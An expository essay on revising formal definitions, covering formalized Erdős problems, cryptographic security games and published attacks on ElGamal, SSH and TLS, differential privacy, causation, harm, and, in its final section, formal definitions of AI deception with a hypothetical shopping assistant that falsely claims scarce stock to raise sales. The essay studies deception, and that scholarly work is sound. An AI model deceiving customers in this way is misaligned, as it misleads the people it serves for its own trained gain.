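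People can reduce this risk by fixing the statement before anyone looks for a proof. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical adaptations. A program called Comparator enforces this principle by rejecting any submission in which the theorem, or any definition it depends on, differs from a trusted copy (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). It would therefore reject a proof that redefined *polyhedron* to suit the theorem, as Delta did.

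Formalizing a statement does not ensure that it is the right one, and the software that checks its proof can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. In response, Breitner wrote and formally verified a checker, which mathematicians used that November on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a checker removes doubts about a proof's inferences, but not about whether its definitions capture the intended concepts.

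### Cases that nobody had settled

Plain errors and inconvenience explain nearly all of these revisions. The best candidate for an unsettled case is Erdős problem 741, which is about splitting a set of numbers so that certain sums of its members have positive density. A set's density is the proportion of whole numbers that belong to it, but this proportion may not approach a single value as one counts higher. For example, the proportion of numbers with an odd number of digits is about 91 percent up to 999 and about 9 percent up to 9,999, and it keeps swinging between such values. One can require a single limiting value, or use the highest value the proportion keeps returning to (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density).

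Erdős's wording did not determine which definition of density to use, and the answer depends on the choice. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the version that requires a single limit and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. The problem was which definition Erdős meant, and he may have had one in mind. Mathematicians already knew about sets with no limiting density and had exact definitions for each way of treating them, so this is not a clear case of open texture. It is also more than a translation error, because there was no single explicit statement to translate.

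Browning and colleagues met the same difficulty with differential equations, where a *solution* may or may not have to be smooth enough for its derivatives to exist in the ordinary sense. When a theorem's intended meaning was unclear, they asked its authors. That is a sensible way to resolve an ambiguity, but it would not work for open texture, because an author who has never considered a case has no intention to report.

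Formalizing can still force people to supply conditions that nobody had written down. Erdős problem 978 asked, for a polynomial f of degree k, whether infinitely many of the values f(n) are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. When k = 3, the answer is no, because only 1 and −1 have no prime divisors, and a cubic takes these values only finitely often. After several attempts to state the problem in Lean, its informal version gained the conditions that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime to the power k − 2 divides every value. *Formal Conjectures* attributes such gaps to authors who leave out trivial exceptions without saying so, which is a gap in the wording rather than in the concept.

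The scarcity of unsettled cases only weakly supports Shapiro and Roberts. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that logicians designed formal systems to fit methods of proof that mathematicians already used. Similarly, most of the concepts in Lean's library had exact textbook definitions long before anyone formalized them. *Polyhedron* caused trouble while mathematicians were still deciding what to count as one, and they rarely formalize a concept at that stage.

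## How definitions of security in cryptography and privacy have been revised

Cryptographers, by contrast, formalized the concept *secure* while they were still deciding what it covered. Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982 the only reason to trust an encryption scheme was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. That year Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy exactly and proved that their own scheme provided it, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Cryptographers have since written thousands of papers in this style and revised their definitions many times. Their opponents also search for awkward cases, which nobody did systematically for the polyhedron.

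### Security as a game

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, required that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees a ciphertext (an encrypted message) learn nothing about the message. Cryptographers usually make this exact with a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an adversary. The version below is for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt.

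1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one.
2. The adversary encrypts any messages it likes, which is why cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger picks b = 0 or b = 1 by a fair coin toss and returns an encryption of the corresponding message, called the challenge.
5. The adversary may encrypt more messages, and then guesses b. Call the guess b′.

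A random guess is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is |Pr[b′ = b] − ½|. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the key length n grows. Encryption must therefore be randomized. If a scheme always encrypted the same message in the same way, the adversary could encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the challenge.

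The ElGamal scheme, from the mid-1980s, is random in this way. A toy version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are the eleven numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Suppose the receiver's secret key is 6. The public key is then 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. To send the message 3, the sender picks a random exponent, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 18³ = 13 (mod 23). The sender then multiplies the message by 13, which serves as a mask, to get 39 = 16 (mod 23), and sends (8, 16). The receiver computes the same mask, 8⁶ = 13 (mod 23), and divides 16 by it to recover 3.

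With eleven numbers, anyone can find the secret key by trial. For groups of realistic size, cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can tell the mask from a random member of the group, even given the public key and the first part of the ciphertext. This decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption implies that ElGamal is secure against chosen-plaintext attack. If the mask were truly random, the second part of the ciphertext would be equally likely to be any member of the group, whichever message the challenger encrypted, and the adversary could only guess. An adversary who does noticeably better than guessing can therefore tell the mask from a random member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

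Now suppose someone intercepts (8, 16) and doubles the second part, which gives 32 = 9 (mod 23). The new ciphertext (8, 9) decrypts to 6. The interceptor has doubled the message without learning what it was, and could outbid a rival this way in a sealed-bid auction. The theorem about ElGamal is still true, because the game tests only whether the adversary learns anything about the message. *Using Symmetric Key Cryptography to Build Secure Channels* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the Onassis Foundation, likewise notes that altering a ciphertext made by either of two common shared-key encryption methods does not break chosen-plaintext security but is clearly undesirable.

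A sealed envelope both hides a letter and makes it hard to alter. Encryption can do one without the other, so comparing it to an envelope does not settle whether ElGamal is secure. The formal definition settles the question, but in a way that many users would not want.

### Letting the adversary decrypt

In the stronger game, the adversary may also ask the challenger to decrypt any ciphertext except the challenge. The adversary always wins this game against ElGamal. For example, the adversary submits the messages 3 and 4, receives the challenge (8, 16), and asks for the decryption of (8, 9), which encrypts double the original message. The answer is 6, so the challenger must have encrypted 3.

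Cryptographers reached this definition in two steps. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung considered an adversary who can have ciphertexts decrypted only before seeing the challenge, like someone using a colleague's computer during lunch. Doubling does not help such an adversary, who can no longer get anything decrypted once the challenge arrives. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after seeing the challenge.

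Chosen-ciphertext security requires that a message stay secret even if an attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted on request. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers gave attackers something close to this ability. The servers sent an error message when a decrypted message had the wrong format. By sending about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones produced the error, an attacker could decrypt an intercepted message. In the same year Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical encryption scheme, related to ElGamal, that meets this definition, and chosen-ciphertext security became the usual goal for public-key encryption.

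A scheme that meets the new definition also meets the old one, because an adversary need not ask for decryptions. Cryptographers kept both definitions under separate names, much as "Euclidean triangle" kept its meaning after people began to discuss curved triangles. So nobody has to decide whether the new definition corrected the old one or replaced it.

Rogaway notes that Goldwasser and Micali proved their definition equivalent to very different-looking alternatives. The definitions of computability also agreed with one another, and Kreisel warned that they might all share one error. The security definitions had a similar problem. They were different ways of saying that the adversary learns nothing, but none of them let the adversary request decryptions, so proving them equivalent could not reveal the omission.

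Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, report that in 2009 Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found that even the stronger definition was being used in different versions. These differed in when and how they forbade the adversary to ask for the decryption of the challenge.

### What the SSH proof left out

System administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to distant computers. SSH divides the data into packets, encrypts each one, and adds a check value that only somebody with the key can compute. The first four bytes of a packet give its length, and SSH encrypts these too. In *Authenticated encryption in SSH* (2002), Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre showed that the standard version had a weakness, proposed several modified versions, and proved them secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. They extended the usual security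 game because SSH numbers its packets, so whether it accepts a packet depends on the packets that came before.

In their game, the adversary submits a complete ciphertext and receives either a message or the same error for every failure. A real server cannot work this way, because it must decrypt the length to know where a packet ends. It decrypts the first block, reads the length, and waits for enough data to test the check value.

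*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes an attack in which the attacker copies a block from the middle of an intercepted packet and sends it as the start of a new one. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a length, although they come from the original message. The attacker then sends random blocks until the server reports a bad check value. The amount of data the server accepted reveals the supposed length, from which the attacker can calculate 32 bits of the original message. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, rejected implausible lengths, so the attack succeeded against it only about once in 262,000 attempts.

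The attack also worked against one of the versions with a security proof. A simpler attack wins the guessing game against that version every time. The adversary submits two messages whose second blocks begin with the numbers 0 and 32, then sends the encrypted second block back as the start of a new packet. If the number is 0, the server rejects the length and disconnects. If it is 32, the server waits for more data, a response that the 2002 game did not include.

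In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson revised the game so that the adversary can send a ciphertext in pieces, which the receiver buffers. They proved that SSH is secure in this sense when it uses a different encryption method, counter mode. The table shows how the adversary's powers grew.

| Definition | What the adversary may do | New case covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext | Encrypt any message | Comparing the challenge with fresh encryptions |
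| Chosen-ciphertext, 1990 | Also have ciphertexts decrypted before the challenge | Temporary access to the receiver's computer |
| Chosen-ciphertext, 1991 | Continue after the challenge | Doubling an ElGamal ciphertext |
| Stateful, 2002 | Also repeat or reorder packets | Replaying an old SSH packet |
| Buffered and stateful, 2010 | Also deliver ciphertexts in pieces | Reading a message through the SSH length field |

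The SSH case differs from ElGamal because nobody doubted that an attacker who reads part of a message has broken the encryption, whereas someone could reasonably have denied that encryption must prevent doubling. The length field was also in the protocol when Bellare and his colleagues analyzed it. So the 2002 game did not describe SSH accurately, and the attack is not evidence that *secure* has open texture. The oversight was common, however. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues write in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that no earlier model of this kind of encryption allowed ciphertexts to arrive in pieces.

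Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a more general version of the revised definition in 2012, and *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* corrected and extended theirs in 2016. The 2016 paper also describes a new attack on servers with the 2009 fix. The attack measures how long the server takes instead of how much data it accepts. Several newer encryption methods met the extended definition but lacked other properties that SSH's designers had wanted, such as hiding where each packet begins and ends. These goals can conflict. Albrecht and colleagues had pointed out in 2009 that sending the packet length unencrypted would stop their attack but reveal the length to everyone.

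### One signature, two owners

The definition of a secure digital signature that Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest proposed in 1984 is a better candidate for open texture. It requires that an adversary who can get somebody to sign any messages the adversary chooses still cannot produce that person's signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes describe a problem that this definition does not address. In an online lottery, Alice signs the number she picked. After the draw, Bob creates a key of his own under which Alice's signature is also valid, and claims her prize.

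In the simplest RSA signatures, a public key consists of a modulus and an exponent. A signature is valid if raising it to the exponent and dividing by the modulus leaves the signed number as the remainder. To see the attack with small numbers, suppose Alice's key is (33, 3) and her signature on 26 is 5, which is valid because 5³ = 125 = 3 · 33 + 26. Bob publishes the key (77, 13). The same signature is valid under his key because dividing 5¹³ by 77 also leaves 26. At realistic sizes, Bob can choose a modulus for which the required exponent is easy to find. This attack fails if everyone must use the same exponent.

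Bob has not forged anything under the 1984 definition, because he produced no new signature under Alice's key. According to Koblitz and Menezes, people then thought of digital signatures as improved handwritten ones, and nobody has a motive to claim someone else's handwriting as their own. Earlier use of the term therefore did not determine whether a secure signature must also identify a single owner. As with Legendre's definition of the polyhedron, the written definition settled a case on which users had not yet formed a view. In 2015, somebody found this weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. An attacker could have used it to obtain a valid certificate for somebody else's site, but the developers fixed it before release.

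### Whether cryptographers discover their definitions

Post thought that Church had discovered something about human calculation rather than chosen a definition. Rogaway (2012) argues in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* that cryptographic definitions, by contrast, are inventions that could have been different. When he helped define shared-key encryption in the late 1990s, he saw only one reasonable way to adapt the work of Goldwasser and Micali. He now prefers another. The older definition allows the encryption algorithm to make random choices, while the newer one forbids this and has the user supply a value that changes with every message. The newer definition also requires that the receiver be able to detect altered ciphertexts. The two definitions differ on what an encryption scheme is as well as on what makes it secure.

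Rogaway also gives an example of a definition that nothing can satisfy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of, say, 160 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can find two files that produce the same string, and the obvious way to formalize this is to require that no efficient algorithm outputs such a pair. But there are more files than strings, so such pairs exist, and so does an efficient program that prints one, even if nobody knows how to write it.

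The usual solution is to define collision resistance for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random. Rogaway objects that the hash functions people use do not belong to such families. He prefers to keep single functions and state each theorem as an explicit method for turning an attack on a protocol into a collision. Everyone roughly agreed which functions should qualify, so the problem was a formal definition that did not fit its purpose rather than an unsettled case.

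### Differential privacy and its relatives

Researchers who publish statistics about people face a similar problem in defining privacy. An early definition, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying details in the published data, such as age and postal code, to appear at least k times. This proved insufficient because if five men of the same age in one postal area all have the same disease, the data reveal each man's diagnosis even though k is 5.

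In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that produces the output rather than of the output itself. A randomized procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

When ε is small, changing one person's record makes little difference to the probability of any result. For example, suppose each person in a survey about drug use tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability ¾ and anyone else with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If everyone answers a second time with new coin tosses, the ratio can reach 9 and ε doubles. One of the definition's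 main attractions is that privacy losses can be added up like this.

In their survey *SoK*, whose 2022 version covers papers up to 2021, Desfontaines and Pejó (2019) count about 225 definitions based on differential privacy. They include every definition presented as new, so the total overstates the variety. Researchers invented some definitions several times under different names, and also gave different definitions the same name. Their earlier summary, *Differential Privacy Relaxations*, mentioned more than a hundred.

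Variants of differential privacy can be sorted by which of seven parts of the original guarantee they change, including how much the attacker already knows, how much computing power the attacker has, and how the two datasets being compared may differ. A common change is to add a small number δ to the right side of the defining inequality, which allows for rare outputs that reveal more. The original definition is the special case in which δ is 0. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that most variants relax or reinterpret the original rather than introduce a new idea of privacy.

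The original inequality defining differential privacy has stayed the same since 2006, partly because researchers gave each of the many later versions its own name. But it is a less reliable guide to practice, because many systems add Gaussian noise, which generally satisfies only the weaker version with δ.

People also disagree about what the inequality protects. Suppose a survey with ε = ln 3 records a contagious disease, and the five members of a household tend to catch it together. Changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 3, but changing all five can change it by a factor of up to 3⁵ = 243. On what Desfontaines and Pejó call the causal view, privacy concerns only the effect of a person's own record, so the factor of 3 is the right measure. On the associative view, privacy concerns what an attacker can infer about the person, and the factor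 of 3 holds only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the others. The ordinary word *privacy* fits both views, so it is unclear how much of privacy the formal definition captures, even though the definition is exact.

### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes think "provable security" is a misleading name because people outside the field take a proof to mean certainty. They prefer to speak of arguments for security. One of their main examples is TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its encryption method was secure and assured readers that common implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills the last block of a message, and in 2003 other researchers used the padding to recover messages. TLS changed in 2006, and in 2011 a new proof covered padding but assumed that an attacker could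 not tell why decryption had failed. A 2013 attack relied on small timing differences that revealed the reason. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this encryption method.

Defenders reply that none of these attacks showed a theorem to be false. Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Watson called Krawczyk's proof "mathematically correct" but said his model did not describe TLS accurately. Similarly, the 2002 theorem about SSH is still true of its game. Paterson and Watson say the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis, but this can only mean that the theorem is weaker evidence about SSH than it had seemed. The later definitions are also better because they cover attacks that the earlier ones missed.

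Rogaway adds that definitions help people find attacks because they specify exactly what an attacker must achieve. When the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme meant to keep messages private and unaltered, he broke it in less than a day because he knew the definition. He admits that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain mistakes or poor choices, but expects people to find and correct them if the definition is important.

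The defense holds for these cases but not for the whole field. The journal version of *Critical perspectives on provable security* contains a table of major results whose proofs were wrong. Other proofs are about the wrong object, like a misformalization in Lean. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. In his version, the devices detect tampering by comparing a number computed from both coordinates of the points they exchange, but real devices used only the first coordinate. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann changed the second coordinates to 0 without being detected. In a quarter of attempts, both devices then used the key 0.

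How serious the criticism is also depends on what people claim for a theorem. Saying that an attack lies outside the model can resemble monster-barring if the model's limits appear only after the attack. Paterson and Watson instead found the hidden assumption and extended the game to cover cases where it fails. This is closer to lemma-incorporation, although they strengthened the definition rather than restricting the theorem. In an Internet standards draft, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) promised that applications using their new encryption methods for SSH would "provably resist" chosen-ciphertext attacks. They recommended counter mode, which did resist the 2009 attack, but nobody could have proved this with the 2002 game, because a server in that game never waits for the rest of a packet.

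## Formal definitions of causation, harm and deception for AI systems

Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe needs definitions of old words such as *harm* and *deceive*. Formal definitions of both exist, and they use the same kind of causal model to describe situations. One definition of harm relies on a definition of causation that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed in 2001. The definition of causation changed in 2005 and again in 2015 after critics found counterexamples, so it is a good example of how such definitions fare.

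### Structural equations

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe such situations with variables and structural equations. For a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would start, the equation is

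F = L ∨ M,

where each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and ∨ means "or". The equation works in one direction only, like an instruction in a computer program. Changing L can change F, but putting out the fire does not undo the lightning. To find out what would have happened without lightning, we replace whatever determines L with L = 0, leave the other equations alone and work out the rest. The model takes background conditions such as dry wood as given.

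The equation for the bottle could have the same form, but then nothing would distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle. With ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, BS for the bottle shattering, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH.

On the 2001 definition, an event X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

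1. Both actually happened.
2. We can fix some of the other variables, not necessarily at their actual values, so that (a) changing X prevents the outcome, and (b) if X stays as it was, the outcome still occurs, even if we reset any of the variables we did not fix to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing is not a further cause.

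Suzy's throw passes because, if we fix Billy's throw at 0, the bottle breaks only if she throws. Billy's throw fails condition (b). If we fix Suzy's throw at 0, whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw. But his rock did not actually hit the bottle, so BH was 0, and resetting it to 0 leaves the bottle whole even though he throws.

### The prisoner and the unfired gun

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so

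D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C.

A loads a gun, B does not shoot, and C fires a different gun. C plainly caused the death, and A did not, because nobody fired the gun that A loaded. The table shows the settings needed to compare the definitions.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B shoots and C does not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but A does not load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
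| Only C changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2001 definition lets us fix B at 1 and C at 0, as in the second and third rows. The prisoner then dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not, so A's loading the gun counts as a cause of the death.

The 2005 version strengthens (b) by requiring that the outcome still occur if we make only some of the changes to the fixed variables and leave the others as they were. In the fourth row, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A is no longer a cause.

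Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made a simpler change. We may still hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. Since C actually shot, the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun, as the last row shows. C is a cause because the prisoner would have lived without C's shot. Suzy also remains a cause, because if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw, the bottle survives. This version does not need (b).

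One can also keep the 2001 definition and change the model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, adds a variable E for "A loads and B shoots", so that E = A ∧ B and D = E ∨ C. E was actually 0, and resetting it to 0 saves the prisoner when C does not shoot, so A fails the original condition (b). This resembles Matthiessen's hidden edges, which saved Euler's formula by counting a solid's parts differently. Halpern proved that one can always block such a false cause by adding variables, without otherwise changing how the old ones depend on each other. But the extra variables may be unnatural, and there may be many of them. When the definition is used to find the causes of software errors, the program's specification determines the variables, and nobody has a principled way of adding more.

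### What the revisions changed

Revising the definition also affected theorems about it. On the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event. Other researchers had used this fact to work out how hard it is for a computer to check for causes. Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that it still held for their revised definition, but Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) showed that it does not. Checking for causes also seems to be harder on the 2005 definition than on the original. It is easier on the 2015 definition than on either.

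The revisions also changed some verdicts. If lightning and a match both start a forest fire and either would have been enough, the first two definitions count each as a cause. The 2015 definition counts only the two together as a cause, and each is "part of a cause". In an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the 2005 definition counts the winner's supporters as causes of the victory, but not the loser's. If a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, it also counts the loser's two supporters as causes. The 2015 definition does not count them as causes even then.

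The prisoner example is not a case of open texture, because speakers had no doubt about the answer and the definition failed to match it. A less clear example is a bodyguard who puts an antidote in somebody's coffee after the assassin has already decided not to use the poison. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive. The first two definitions imply that it did, because the antidote would have mattered if the assassin had used the poison. In 2008 Halpern dealt with such cases by adding a ranking of how normal situations are. On the 2015 definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause. Halpern finds this reasonable but admits that intuitions may differ.

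Unlike the definitions of computability, which all picked out the same functions, the three definitions of causation disagree about many of the cases that made a formal definition necessary, though they agree when the but-for test is enough. Halpern writes that he knows no way to show that any of them is right, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

All three definitions give an answer only relative to a model, and two reasonable models of the same event can lead to different answers. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage because people can then argue openly about which model is better. It also means an exact definition can leave the disputed part of a case to whoever chooses the variables.

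*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalizes the 2015 definition of causation to settings without structural equations. The idea is that A caused B if, given some suitable further fact, B would not have happened without A. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) questions the treatment of "what would have happened." Suppose a student attends a revision class and passes an exam. In Pearl's models, forcing the student to attend would change nothing, because the student attended anyway. In the new framework it can make a difference. In one example, the probability of passing in the imagined alternative is about 0.88 if nobody intervenes and 0.91 if somebody makes the student attend. Definitions of harm depend on such comparisons, so they could change even if nobody revised the concept of harm.

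### Two definitions of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Lawmakers have not done so. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and people it consulted had asked it to define the term. Two groups published formal definitions of harm in 2022.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the common philosophical view that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

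harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)),

where U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero, so a benefit to one patient does not cancel a harm to another.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rates are the same, but the researchers report that doctors prefer Treatment 1. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 if survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.

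Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. An event harms somebody if

1. the outcome is worse for the person than the default, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the sense of the 2015 definition of causation.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

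In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack did not make him worse off, but it seems to have harmed him. The 2015 definition counts the heart attack as the cause of his death for the same reason that it counts Suzy's throw as the cause of the bottle breaking. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by considering only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler another way to get the desired result.

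The default utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs. A waiter who gets no tip had reason to expect one in the United States, but not in much of Europe. These cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the default.

### Counterexamples on both sides

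Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. The obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, so the drug did no harm under the definition proposed by Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment.

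They also offer counterexamples of their own. In one, an officer could rescue a drowning soldier but does not. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is none. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems wrong to say that the officer's inaction harmed him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of death and as a harm. The same step correctly identifies Suzy as a cause, but it gives a doubtful result here.

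In another example, Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft does not count as a harm. To count it as one, we would have to set the default above the $1 he started with.

The two groups also disagree about how harmful the treatments are. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm by how far the outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, so its harm is 0.20. Under Treatment 1, 20 percent die of the disease, and 80 percent of them would have survived on Treatment 2, so Treatment 1's harm is 0.16. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually judge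 a medicine's harms against no treatment, not against the best choice for each patient.

Beckers and colleagues consider no treatment a bad default because a doctor who never treated anyone would harm nobody, and would look better than one who used Treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against expected utility instead of minimizing harm alone. They subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility, where λ measures how strongly one wants to avoid harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. No treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3, so the objection is fair only against an extreme aversion to harm.

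Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a different problem, which arises with more than two treatments. They imagine three treatments for latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
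| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose that doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm one. They would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, because half the patients would reach 5, which is better than any result without treatment. They would then switch from strong antibiotics to weak ones, because half the patients would be at 2 on the strong ones, which is worse than any result on the weak ones. These two apparently sensible switches would leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than if they had gone untreated.

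Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which puts all three treatments at 3.5 if the ranks serve as utilities. This prevents circles but makes Treatments 1 and 2 equally good in the earlier example, which is the result Richens and colleagues wanted to avoid. Comparing every treatment with the same default also prevents the circle, since each treatment then gets a single score. So the three-treatment example is a stronger objection to changing the default between comparisons than to the 2022 definition.

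The definitions still coexist. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, treats causal and counterfactual harm as two different quantities. Separate names prevented confusion in cryptography, but a regulator cannot use them to determine which kind of harm a law prohibits.

### Deception without a human deceiver

The best-known formal definition of deception comes from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023). Under it, an agent S deceives another agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the claim although it is false, and S does not believe it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that S need not lie, because true statements and strategic omissions can also deceive.

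Definitions of deception for AI systems must define belief and intention in terms of behavior, since we can't assume that a program has a mind like a person's. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a game between two players, S and T. S is usually strong but sometimes weak, and can defend or retreat. T cannot see whether S is strong or weak, and attacks only if S retreats. S's best policy is always to defend, even when weak. To test whether S intends to prevent an attack, we ask what S would do if T were certain not to attack. S would then be content with the honest policy of retreating when weak. This means that a weak S defends in order to prevent an attack, and so misleads T on purpose.

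Other researchers have kept some of these conditions and dropped others.

| Definition | Must the system intend to mislead? | Must somebody be misled? | Condition on the system's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and others, 2023 | It must intend to cause the other's decision | Yes | It does not believe the claim |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) | Yes | No, an attempt is enough | It considers the claim false |
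| *AI Deception* (2025) | No | Yes, in a way that benefits the system | None |
| *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* | No | Yes, by acting as though the claim were true | It does not act as though the claim were true |

Suppose a shopping assistant tells customers that only two of an item are left, because saying so increased sales during training. The stock list shows 300, and the assistant keeps taking orders. If a customer believes the claim and buys the item, the assistant has deceived the customer under the last two definitions, whatever its intentions. Under the first two, the answer also depends on why it made the claim. If customers ignore the claim, it can still be deception only under the second definition.

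Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a language model to believe something. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution in using the word *deception* unless an experiment shows that the model misleads somebody while privately having an accurate picture of the facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes attributing a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior, but finds this hard to apply to language models, for instance when they are playing a role.

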